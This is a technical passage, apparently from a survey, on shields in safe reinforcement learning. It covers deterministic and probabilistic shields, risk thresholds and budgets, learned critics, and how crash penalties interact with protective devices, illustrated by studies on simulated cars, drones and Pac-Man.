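Replacing actions makes it harder to assign rewards. Suppose the agent chooses to turn left, but the shield brakes instead and the car receives a reward. If the agent credits the reward to turning left, it may keep choosing that turn forever, because the result is as good as braking. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that was carried out. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find that whether this works depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms can learn from any recorded action, but others assume that their current policy chose every action in the data, which is false when the shield supplies one. A designer can also penalize the agent for each blocked choice, which changes the objective.

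Where the shield is placed also affects exploration. If it always replaces unsafe actions with braking, the agent gets a lot of experience of braking and little of the other safe actions. Choosing a random safe replacement spreads the experience more evenly but makes the agent's behaviour more random. Giving the agent a list of allowed actions avoids both problems because the agent makes every choice itself.

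Krasowski and colleagues compared the placements on a pendulum and on a simulated drone hovering under random disturbances, training each of five learning algorithms ten times. None of the shielded agents broke the safety rule, while unshielded agents still broke it after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacing unsafe choices with random safe ones gave the highest average reward. The list-based method did less well there, but the drone's actions vary continuously, and the method could only describe the safe ones as a box centred on the middle of the full range. For tasks with only a few possible actions, Krasowski and colleagues found lists easy to use and effective.

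### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they eventually find the best policy in any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the proof carries over to a shielded task, because the shield and the environment can be combined into a single MDP. The agent then converges to the best policy that the shield allows. Their argument has three conditions:

- The shield does not change over time.
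- If the shield replaces an action, it picks the replacement with fixed probabilities for each situation.
- The agent can observe the state of the shield as well as that of the environment.

The tank shows why the third condition matters. At 50 litres, the shield lets the agent close the valve if it has been open for three seconds, but not if it has been open for one. An agent that sees only the water level would find that the same action at the same level sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. For a simple rule such as "never touch a wall", the agent's position may already determine what the shield allows, in which case the agent needs no extra information.

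The argument adds no guarantee for algorithms that didn't already have one, such as the deep Q-networks that Alshiekh and colleagues used in their driving experiment.

### A car that never hit the wall

In that experiment, a simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn at most 7.5 degrees. The agent observed its position and heading and chose one of eight directions. It received a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each counterclockwise step. Hitting a wall brought a penalty and a restart.

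The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. A car heading straight for a wall needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and moves about 23 pixels closer while turning, so 60 pixels left enough room to avoid a crash. Computing the shield took 2 seconds.

The unshielded agent earned more reward as training went on but was still crashing at the end. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. A shield built from an accurate model prevents crashes by design, so the more informative result is that its restrictions did not slow learning. One likely reason is that the shielded agent spent its time driving instead of restarting after crashes. Alshiekh and colleagues plot the rewards but give no crash counts, and the task is simple, with fixed walls.

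Their other experiments gave mixed results on performance:

- In a small grid world with bombs, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest score. The shielded agent did, and so did an unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty.
- In a larger grid with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path was a shielded one that submitted three ranked actions and paid no penalty for corrections. Shielded agents that submitted one action or paid penalties settled for worse paths.
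- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner.
- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine had to surface. The scores were about the same with and without it.

In two later tests, the agent had to avoid a moving opponent, and the researchers computed the shield as if the opponent were trying to hit or catch the agent. In a drone task from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone, but the shielded one learned the task in a fraction of the time. In a similar grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, where the opponent actually followed a fixed patrol route, the unshielded agent was still getting caught at the end of training. Bettina Könighofer co-wrote both papers and the original one.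 Krasowski and colleagues, a separate group, also found that shielded agents learned about as fast as unshielded ones or faster.

### Shielding during training or only afterwards

A designer could train the agent without a shield in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, and add the shield only for real use. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared this with shielding from the start. They call adding the shield after training "post-shielding", but other papers use that name for a shield that also replaces the agent's choices during training.

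Brorholt and colleagues used five simulated tasks, including an oil pump, a voltage converter and a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. They also trained unshielded agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for breaking the safety rule. They repeated each training ten times and tested each agent on 1,000 runs. Larger penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety. In one task, the agent had to keep a ball bouncing, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball go dead. It learned to do this with about 48 hits in two minutes, but its policy could still let the ball go dead. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that adjusting the reward is not enough to enforce safety, although they tested no penalty above 1,000.

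Agents that trained with the shield performed better than those that received it afterwards. The results for the car-following task, where a lower cost is better, show how large the difference can be:

| When the shield was active | How it chose among safe replacements | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training and use | not applicable | 6,912 | not applicable |
| Only after training | at random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
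| Only after training | to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Only after training | to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Only after training | by the agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |

Training with the shield lowered the cost by 39% compared with adding it after training and replacing unsafe actions at random. Choosing the replacements more carefully recovered at most 5%. An agent trained without a shield may have built its whole strategy around actions that the shield then blocks, and it never practised what to do instead. Replacement worked in the drone task of Krasowski and colleagues, which is compatible with this result because their shield was active throughout training.

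Brorholt and colleagues gave up strict proof to handle tasks in which speeds and positions vary continuously. They divided the possible states into small regions, simulated each action from a few points in every region, and used the results to solve the game. The simulations can miss a rare transition, and with too few points the shield for the bouncing ball let the ball stop bouncing. With more points, a million runs by an agent acting at random produced no violations. For the car-following task, the estimated chance of a safe run was at least 99.9995%, with 99% confidence, which allows up to one failure per 200,000 runs on average. A rigorous calculation for the ball took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the sampled version.

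### What the guarantee covers

If the agent starts in the winning region and the environment does only what the model allows, a rigorously computed shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the written rule. The guarantee then holds for every policy, including an untrained one that acts at random.

A shield doesn't protect against dangers that its rule leaves out. The *Seaquest* shield makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out, but the shield's two rules don't cover the enemies that can destroy the submarine. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the rule deliberately, so that unavoidable collisions caused by others don't count as violations. Under such a rule, a car that is hit while stopped at a red light hasn't committed a violation.

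The guarantee also depends on correct observations. A shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked "collision" may still let it hit a building that its camera fails to recognise. If the environment does something the model rules out, such as adding 3 litres to the tank in a second, the game counts as won by the agent and the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee also does not cover progress. A car parked forever at the side of the road satisfies "never collide", and Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious shield may leave the agent with no better option.

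### When no action is completely safe

The opponent in the game can choose any event the model allows, however unlikely. Suppose the wind pushes a drone off course with a probability of 5% at each step. Three pushes in a row happen about once in 8,000 attempts, but the shield treats a crash that requires them as if it were certain. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a test with such wind, in which the zero-risk shield sent the drone on the longest route, all the way around a building. The drone earned less reward than with shields that tolerated a small risk.

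That drone had a safe route, but if the model also included a small chance of sensor failure at every step, the opponent could make the sensors fail at the worst moment on any route. The winning region might then be empty, in which case no zero-risk shield would exist.

The same problem arises on the large driving map of Löhr and colleagues. Given the true probabilities, a zero-risk shield would block the hazard cells and leave the detour open, and the car would lose 5.4 points per drive. But this works only if every cell of the detour has a crash probability of exactly zero, which no amount of driving can establish. After 10,000 safe entries into each cell, the crash probability could still plausibly be as high as 0.019% per cell, or 2.5% for the whole detour. A shield that had to rule out every plausible crash would block both the detour and the shortcut, and the car could at best stay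 parked.

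## How does a shield work when some risk cannot be avoided?

If every route carries some risk, a shield has to compare risks, so its model needs the probability of each possible event. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) calculate how dangerous each action is and block any action whose danger exceeds a threshold.

### The lowest risk after each action

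The danger of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Jansen and colleagues assume the best case, in which the agent makes the safest available choice at every later step. Two equations define an action's risk under that assumption:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

m(s) = the smallest risk(s, a) over all actions a

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest crash probability the agent can still achieve from s′. In a crash state, m is 1. Programs called model checkers compute m for the other states by value iteration. They start m at 0 in those states, then apply the equations to every state repeatedly until the values settle.

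On Löhr and colleagues' large driving map, a car outside the hazard belt can always take the detour, so its lowest risk is 0. Driving into the first of the belt's twelve rows has a risk of 1.2%, because a car that survives can turn round and leave. The second row has a risk of 2.4%, because the car must cross the first row again to leave. The risk peaks at 7.0% for the sixth and seventh rows, then falls as the car gets closer to the far side.

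This model, too, can leave out the rewards. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. Jansen and colleagues include the positions of the player and the ghosts but leave out which dots remain. For one maze, this reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They estimate how the ghosts behave by counting the moves ghosts make in small mazes.

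The shield looks only ten steps ahead because even the reduced model is too large for a full calculation. With no time limit, the player's chance of being caught would also often be 100% whatever it did, and errors in the model would accumulate.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

With an absolute threshold λ, the shield allows an action if its risk is at most λ. On the large map, a λ of 5% would let the car into the first four rows of the belt but not the fifth, where the risk is 5.9%.

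An absolute threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action. If a car starts to skid and its safest manoeuvre has a 6% risk, a λ of 5% blocks every action. The designer could make an exception for the safest action, but then λ would no longer be an upper limit on risk.

Jansen and colleagues therefore use a relative threshold δ, between 0 and 1. The shield allows an action if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ m(s)

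With a δ of 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk:

| Risk of the action | δ × risk | Lowest available risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | allow |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.02 | allow |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.02 | block |

A higher δ makes the shield stricter. At δ = 0 the shield allows every action, and at δ = 1 it allows only the safest ones. It allows the safest action at any δ, so the agent always has an action available.

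The drawback is that the shield allows more risk where the situation is already bad. If the safest action has a 30% risk, a δ of 0.5 allows a risk of 60%. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every risky action, even one that crashes once in a billion attempts. On the large map, such a shield would keep the car out of the belt. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues saw this in all four of their test tasks, where the relative shield behaved exactly like a shield that allows no crash. They also tested a version that subtracts the lowest risk from the action's risk and compares the difference with a fixed margin.

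Jansen and colleagues measured how often a learning agent won at Pac-Man in its first 300 games:

| Maze size | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the player rarely or never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. In a second task, a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other vehicles. It completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

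### How small risks add up

A threshold on each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. A shield with a λ of 1% would allow an agent to make 100 independent decisions that each have a 1% chance of a crash. The agent would get through all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it would crash in about 63% of runs.

The same thing happens on the large driving map. With a λ of 7%, the shield allows each of the twelve moves through the belt, although the whole crossing has a crash probability of 13.5%. At every row, the shield calculates the risk as if the car will now leave by the safest way out, but a car that turns back only when forced to can keep driving forward. The subtraction version with a margin of 2.5 percentage points would also let the car cross, because each move raises the lowest achievable risk by at most 2.4 points. Both shields would also let the car drive in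 and out of the first row any number of times, and after 58 entries it would more likely than not have crashed.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a stricter alternative, which assumes that the agent makes the worst possible choices later on. If an action's risk is below λ even then, the limit holds whatever the agent does. But on the large map, an agent making the worst choices would circle in the belt until the car crashed, so every action would have a risk of 100% and the shield would block them all.

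Heck and colleagues give a smaller example. An agent passes through three steps, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% chance of a crash. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a safe action or a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash. Suppose the designer wants a crash probability of at most 20% for the whole run:

| Gambles taken | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Only the first | 19% |
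| Only the second | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

If the agent takes a gamble, its lowest achievable crash probability from that step is 19%, compared with 10% for the safe action. An absolute threshold of 20% allows both gambles, as does a relative threshold of 0.5. To enforce the limit without blocking both gambles, a shield has to record whether the agent took the first before allowing or blocking the second.

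A shield can keep the overall risk within a limit, ε, by dividing that limit among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk limit and switches to a backup policy when an action would exceed it. If the step limits add up to at most ε, and the backup policy alone meets the overall limit from the start, the chance of a violation is at most ε. For 100 steps and an overall limit of 5%, the designer could allow 0.05% per step.

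The simple sum overestimates the risk because it counts some risks several times. At each row of the hazard belt, the step's limit has to cover both the move and the danger of leaving from there. The limits for the twelve rows would have to total at least 49% before the shield let the car through, even though the true risk of crossing is 13.5%.

### Why a safe shield has to block some safe policies

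A no-crash shield prevents every violation and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. But Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee both in every task once the designer tolerates a crash probability between 0 and 100%.

The proof uses a task with two branches. In driving terms, a coin flip sends a car to a northern or a southern road. On either road, the agent can stop, which is safe, or continue, which always ends in a crash. The limit on the crash probability is 50%. An agent meets this limit if it continues only on the northern road or only on the southern road, but it always crashes if it continues on both.

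Suppose some shield guarantees the limit and never interferes with a safe agent. Consider what it does when an agent on the northern road wants to drive on:

- If the shield blocks the agent, it also blocks one that would have stopped in the south. That agent was safe, so the shield has interfered with a safe policy.
- If the shield lets the agent drive on, it has to block driving on in the south to keep the crash probability at 50%. It then interferes with an agent that drives on only in the south, which was also safe.

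Both cases contradict the assumption. Heck and colleagues extend the argument to any limit above 0% and below 100% by adding a chance event at the start.

A crash probability describes all the runs a policy could produce, but the shield observes only one. On the northern road, the shield cannot see what the agent would have done in the south. A designer who could inspect the complete policy in advance could calculate its crash probability directly, but the theorem concerns shields that must work with any policy and see only its choices so far. Shields used during training have this limitation because the policy keeps changing.

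### Assuming the best or the worst about unseen runs

Since the shield can't see the other branches, it has to assume something about them. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent makes the safest choices everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added:

added risk = Σ (probability of reaching this point) × (lowest risk after the choice − lowest risk before it)

The shield allows a choice if the total added risk, including that choice, stays within the gap between the overall limit and the lowest crash probability the task permits. In the three-step task, that gap is 20% − 10%, or 10 percentage points. The first gamble adds 9 points, so the shield allows it. The second would add another 9 points, but only in the 90% of runs that reach it, so it counts as 8.1. That would bring the total to 17.1 points, so the shield blocks the second gamble.

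The optimistic shield fails on the two roads. The gap is 50 points, and driving on in the north adds 50% × 100%, which exactly fills it, so the shield allows it. The same calculation lets the car drive on in the south if the coin sends it there. An agent that drives on in both places therefore always crashes, even with the shield. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the agent's choices so far in the current run are consistent with some safe policy.

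A pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent will make the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It starts from the highest possible crash probability, and the agent has to lower that to the limit before it may take any risk. In the three-step task, the highest probability is 27.1%, so the agent has to lower it by 7.1 points to reach the 20% limit. If the agent tries to gamble at once, the shield replaces the gamble with the safe action. This lowers the probability by 8.1 points, so the agent can then take the second gamble. The resulting crash probability is 19%.

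On both roads, this shield blocks the agent from driving on, because it assumes that a crash is certain on the road it cannot see. It always keeps the crash probability within the limit, but it often blocks agents that were safe.

### Shields that cannot be loosened further

On the two roads, a designer can improve on the pessimistic shield by letting the agent drive on in the north but not in the south. The crash probability is then at most 50%, and allowing any other policy as well would exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated.

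A task can have many saturated shields. The designer could permit driving on only in the south, or let the agent drive on with probability 0.3 in the north and 0.7 in the south. Each of these shields allows policies that the others block, so none is the most permissive overall. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet, but the proof gives no general way to compute one. They approach it step by step from a record of what an agent has tried to do:

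1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take one choice from the record, together with everything that happened in the run before it.
3. Add this choice to the allowed ones and calculate the highest crash probability that any agent could now reach.
4. Keep the addition if that probability is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.

The shield is safe after every step, and its decisions on the recorded choices match those of some saturated shield. Which choices it permits depends on the order in which they are recorded. If the northern road comes up first, the shield lets the agent drive on there and from then on rejects driving on in the south.

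The procedure can also run while the agent is in use. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time, then checks after the run whether it can allow that choice in future. Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield in the middle of a run would be unsafe. Every run would start with the same strict shield. If the coin came up north, the shield would add the northern choice, find that the limit still held and let the car drive on. It would do the same with the southern choice if the coin came up south. The car would therefore crash whichever way the coin landed, even though each update passed the check.

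### Drone deliveries

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four tasks, including two drone-delivery maps. The drones must avoid obstacles and cross a zone where they can collide with other drones to reach their targets. On the smaller map, an agent trained only for reward crashed in 24% of runs without a shield. The table shows its crash probability and the share of its choices that each shield allowed.

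| Shield | Crashes, 5% limit | Choices allowed | Crashes, 20% limit | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Built from a record | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during use | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Subtraction version of the relative shield | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 23.4% | 81.3% | 24.2% | 100% |

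The optimistic shield exceeded both limits, and the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than one that allowed only the safest actions. The subtraction shield switched from blocking nearly every risk to blocking nothing. The two constructed shields stayed within the limits and used most of the permitted risk.

The heuristic shield did better on the larger drone map, where the unshielded agent crashed in 91% of runs. With a limit of 20%, the subtraction version allowed 91.5% of the agent's choices and kept crashes to 13.9%, while the shield built from a record allowed 74.3% of choices, with crashes at 20.0%. A shield without a guarantee can therefore turn out to be both safer and more permissive, but the designer has to test each combination of task, agent and setting to know whether it is.

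The constructed shields also need a lot of data, because they treat two runs that reach the same place by different paths as separate cases. The researchers used a record of a million steps for each agent. Most of the gain came within the first 40,000 steps, except for the reward-driven agent on the smaller drone map. For an agent that acted at random on that map, the shield built from a record was no more permissive than the strictest one, even with a limit of 20%. This is probably because random agents seldom repeat a long sequence of actions. A simpler version that uses only the current state allowed 81% of the random agent's choices, compared with 72%, and crashes stayed at 2.7%.

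In all four tasks, some policy had no crash risk. The experiments therefore compare shields that are allowed to tolerate risk, but they do not test the harder case in which every policy has some. The theorems cover that case if at least one policy meets the risk limit. They also assume that the designer knows the task's probabilities exactly.

### A risk budget in the state

A shield can work without guesses about unseen branches if the agent has to declare how it will divide the permitted risk between them. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds this into the task. Every state gets a risk budget b, the largest crash probability the agent may still incur from there. A run starts with the overall limit as its budget.

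At each step, the agent chooses an action and a budget for every state that could follow. The shield enforces two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s′) ≤ b(s)

b(s′) ≥ m(s′)

The first condition is that the new budgets may not exceed the old one on average. The second is that each new budget must be at least the lowest risk the agent can achieve from the corresponding state. A crash state always needs a budget of 1, so each chance of a crash uses up part of the old budget.

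In the two-road example, the agent starts with a budget of 50%. Before the coin flip, it can assign 100% to the north and 0% to the south, which averages 50%. It may then drive on in the north but has to stop in the south. It could also reverse the split or choose any other with the same average. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because an agent that declares its budgets gives the shield information that an ordinary policy does not.

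The agent can also choose its actions at random, as long as the average over its choices fits the budget. On the large driving map, it can therefore follow the mixture that no crash penalty could single out. It takes the shortcut on a random 37% of drives, with a budget of 13.5%, and the detour on the rest, with a budget of 0, for an average budget of 5%. On the shortcut, the budget falls to 12.4% after the first row and reaches 0 after the last. A car that started toward the belt with a budget of 5% would have 2.7% left after two rows. Crossing the third row requires 3.6%, so the shield would make the car turn back.

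Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses its actions and budgets from the current state and budget keeps the crash probability within the limit. This holds throughout training, even before the agent has learned anything. They also prove that the best policy in the extended task is as good as the best safe policy in the original task, even if that safe policy uses the whole history.

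The optimality result requires exact values of m. In practice, a computer approximates them, and ordinary value iteration approaches the exact values from below. An estimate that is too low could let the agent enter a state from which it can no longer stay within its budget. The researchers therefore use a version of value iteration that also produces an upper bound. As this bound tightens, the best return in the extended task approaches the true optimum, provided that some policy has a crash probability strictly below the limit. The theorem does not guarantee that an ordinary learning algorithm will find the policy with the best return.

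The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training in every test task, with permitted crash probabilities between 0.1% and 5%. The tasks included crossing a bridge over lava and a Pac-Man maze with about 100,000 states. In every task, the shielded agents earned more reward than two standard algorithms that try to learn the limit along with the task. The shielded agents learned more slowly than unshielded ones, especially in the lava task, where an unshielded agent heads straight for the goal. The extra budget also enlarges the set of states and actions, which can itself slow learning.

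The guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities that affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the budget to models that specify only a set of possible probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its shield on probabilities learned during training.

### Replacing the model with a learned estimate

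For a robot with continuous movements, a designer may have no usable model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the risk budget but replaces the calculated values with estimates from a neural network called the backup critic. The budget now limits the expected total cost of a run, where each step above a speed limit might add one point. The backup critic estimates the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action.

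The agent proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget for each. If the average fits the current budget, the shield does not change the proposal. Otherwise it mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the average within the budget. If even the safest action seems to exceed the budget, the agent has to take that action.

The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the critic:

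expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs. With a γ of 0.99, the bound increases by 200 times the error. An error of 0.01 therefore adds 2 points, which may be acceptable for a budget of 10. But if a crash costs 1 point and the designer wants an expected cost of at most 0.05, the same error makes the bound useless. Limiting the increase to 0.01 would require an error of at most 0.00005.

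The designer can't calculate Δ without knowing the true costs, and one badly estimated state is enough to make it large. A critic trained without examples of a certain kind of crash may assign zero cost to the actions leading to it, and the shield would then allow them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point to conditions under which the error shrinks to zero with enough data. They also suggest starting with a smaller budget to leave a margin for the error.

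The optimality result for ProSh covers only tasks in which each action has one certain result. When chance decides the next state, the agent can't distribute the budget freely, because each possible next state gets its own estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. On the two roads, both minimums are zero, so a budget of 50% before the coin flip becomes 50% on each road. The agent can drive on half the time on either road, but it can't save the whole budget for the road where driving on is worth more. For future work, the researchers suggest learning a rule for dividing the risk.

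ProSh was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs for each. In two tasks with a speed limit, the average cost stayed below the limit of 10 points throughout training. When robots had to circle without leaving an area, costs stayed within the limit after a short initial period. In the hardest tasks, robots had to reach a goal among hazards with a cost limit of 5. The average cost was mostly below that, but variation between runs took it over the limit in one task. Two competing methods earned more reward there but kept exceeding the limit. A third stayed safe but earned almost no reward.

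### Judging several steps at once

Some shields have no model of the future and check only the next step or two. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead chooses between longer behaviours, called options, such as driving to the next junction. The shield estimates the chance that the agent will complete the whole option safely. If an option has 20 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the whole option is safe with probability 0.82.

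Written rules give the probability that each step is safe, and a critic learns from experience how these probabilities combine over an option. The shield multiplies the agent's preference for each option by the option's estimated probability of being safe, then rescales the results so that they add to 1. If the agent has equal preferences for two options, and one is certainly safe while the other has a 50% chance of being safe, it will choose them with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third.

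Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so a late attempt to brake could fail. An agent with a critic trained beforehand on separately collected experience committed 98% fewer safety violations during training than one whose shield checked single steps. When the critic learned along with the agent, it committed 75% fewer. Both versions learned to reach the goal about as well as the single-step agent.

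These are large improvements, but the method does not set a limit on the crash probability. The shield makes dangerous options less likely, but rules one out only if its estimated safety is exactly zero. It also does not account for what happens after an option ends, so risks can still add up from one junction to the next. The experiments all used the same city simulator, with ready-made options, correct rules and error-free sensors.

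## How does a shield change the risk tolerance the agent needs?

If a shield stops every crash, the size of the crash penalty makes no difference. If crashes are still possible, the penalty can matter, and when the shield prevents most of them, the agent may need a much larger penalty than it would without a shield.

These results follow from arithmetic on Löhr and colleagues' large driving map, where the shortcut saves 45 steps but leads to a crash in 13.5% of drives. On this map, the agent's implied risk tolerance t is about 45 / (254 + c), where c is the crash penalty.

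### A shield that stops every crash

If a shield blocks every hazard cell and the rest of the map is safe, the car never crashes. It takes the detour and gets a return of 164 whether the crash penalty is 0, 40 or 45 million, so the designer can leave crashes out of the reward.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) compared this approach with raising the penalty for collisions. Two agents had to reach their targets on small grid maps without hitting each other. Raising the penalty for unshielded agents did not guarantee that collisions would stop. A shield that supervised both agents prevented every collision on every map.

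A high penalty can even make the agent take a longer route than necessary behind such a shield if it misjudges a safe road. Suppose the large map had a second safe detour of 156 steps, and the agent wrongly gave the 136-step detour a crash probability of 0.1%. With a penalty of 40, the error lowers the estimated return of the shorter detour by about 0.3 points, and the agent still takes it. With a penalty of 44,700, the error lowers the estimate by about 45 points, so the agent drives 20 extra steps even though the shorter detour is safe.

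The penalty still matters for any kind of crash the shield's rule doesn't cover. If the rule covers walls but not pedestrians, only the reward discourages the agent from endangering pedestrians.

### A shield with a threshold

Now let the shield allow any route whose crash probability is at most λ. In a single choice between a risky route and a safe one, the agent takes the risk only if its objective favours the risky route and the shield allows it:

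highest crash risk taken = the smaller of t and λ

| Crash penalty (c) | Tolerance without a shield (t) | With λ = 1% | With λ = 5% | With λ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.3% | 1% | 5% | 15.3% |
| 4,250 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 44,700 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a λ of 5%, every penalty from 0 to about 646 gives the same result, because the shield is stricter than the reward in that range. A designer who tested penalties of 10, 100 and 500 would see no difference and might conclude that the agent ignores the penalty. Above about 646, the reward is stricter, so the shield has nothing to block in this choice.

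An agent with a lenient reward uses all the risk the shield permits, as long as doing so raises its return. With the original penalty of 40, each percentage point of crash risk the agent takes on the shortcut raises its average return by about 0.4 points. If the shield gives it a risk budget of 5% for the whole drive, the agent uses the full budget by taking the shortcut on 37% of drives, which raises its average return from 164 to 166. With a penalty of 100, it uses none of the budget. Heck and colleagues' reward-driven drones also used up the permitted risk behind the shields built from a record.

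The rule has two limits. It applies to the crash probability of the whole choice, so it fails if λ applies only to single moves whose risks add up. The shield can also change the agent's tolerance, t, by making the safe route worse. Suppose the shield enforces a low speed near obstacles, which adds 30 steps to the detour but none to the shortcut. The detour's return falls to 134, and t rises from 15.3% to 25.5%. If λ is 20%, the agent would now take a shortcut with an 18% crash risk, which it would have refused before.

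### A shield that prevents most crashes

Some protective devices rescue the agent only once it is in danger. Suppose the car has an emergency brake that prevents nine out of ten crashes in the hazard belt, and the drive then continues unaffected. The crash probability falls from 1.2% to 0.12% per hazard cell, and from 13.5% to about 1.4% for the whole shortcut.

The penalty needed to deter the agent from the shortcut then rises from about 80 to about 2,900, because the agent still saves 45 steps but is now penalized for a crash only about a tenth as often.

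| Crash penalty | Crashes without the brake | Crashes with the brake |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty of 40, the brake works as the designer hoped. With a penalty of 100, adding the brake makes the agent switch from the detour to the shortcut, which raises the crash rate from 0 to 1.4%.

A weaker brake can raise the crash rate. If it prevented only half of the crashes, the shortcut's risk would be 7.0%, still below this agent's tolerance of 12.7%, so the agent would take the shortcut and the crash rate would rise from 0 to 7.0%. A better brake prevents more crashes, but deterring the agent from the shortcut then requires a larger penalty. The break-even penalty is about 390 for a brake that works half the time and about 31,000 for one that works 99 times in 100.

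The agent with a penalty of 100 is right to switch to the shortcut, because its expected return rises from 164 to about 204. If the penalty matches the actual harm of a crash, the designer should welcome the change. But the designer may have chosen 100 only because it kept the car off the shortcut. If the harm is actually equivalent to losing 10,000 points, the shortcut is worth about 62 points per drive, less than the 164 from the detour the agent gave up.

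The brake also hides the danger from a learning agent. After 100 drives on the shortcut, almost every agent without the brake has crashed at least once, while about 24% of agents with the brake have never crashed. If one of these crash-free agents ignores the brake's activations and concludes from its record that the risk is zero, even a penalty of 45 million will not deter it.

### Risk compensation

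Risk compensation is safety engineers' term for people's tendency to take more risks when they have more protection. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) applies the idea to developers of AI agents that make bookings and payments. It suggests that if automatic recovery from failed transactions becomes cheap and reliable, developers may put less effort into checking beforehand that an agent is doing what its user wants. The paper calls this a moral hazard and offers it as a hypothesis, without data. A designer who lowers the crash penalty after installing a shield would be responding similarly.

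The car differs from a human driver in two ways. A driver may fear injury or punishment even with good brakes, while the agent responds only to the returns it has estimated. It therefore changes its behavior exactly as much as the reward makes worthwhile, and a designer can calculate that change in advance. A driver can also become bolder on the day the new brakes arrive, but an agent that has finished learning keeps its policy. If the agent learned to take the detour with a penalty of 100 and the designer adds the brake afterwards, it keeps taking the detour. It reverses that choice only if it learns or plans with the brake in place.

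Designers sometimes want this bolder behaviour. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent controls a simulated machine and decides how long to wait before its next correction. Longer waits reduce communication but leave more time for something to go wrong. Agents trained without a safeguard needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per run as agents trained with one on the same reward.

### Charging for attempted danger

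The agent on the shortcut takes more risks because it receives no penalty when the shield prevents a crash. A designer can correct this by penalizing the attempts that the shield blocks as well as actual crashes.

To deter this agent, the penalty for each prevented crash has to be at least 310 points. Reusing the crash penalty of 100 is not enough. The brake prevents a crash about 0.13 times per drive, so that penalty would lower a return of 204 by only about 13 points. A real crash lowers the return by 354 points because the agent also loses the reward for arriving, whereas the car still arrives after a prevented crash.

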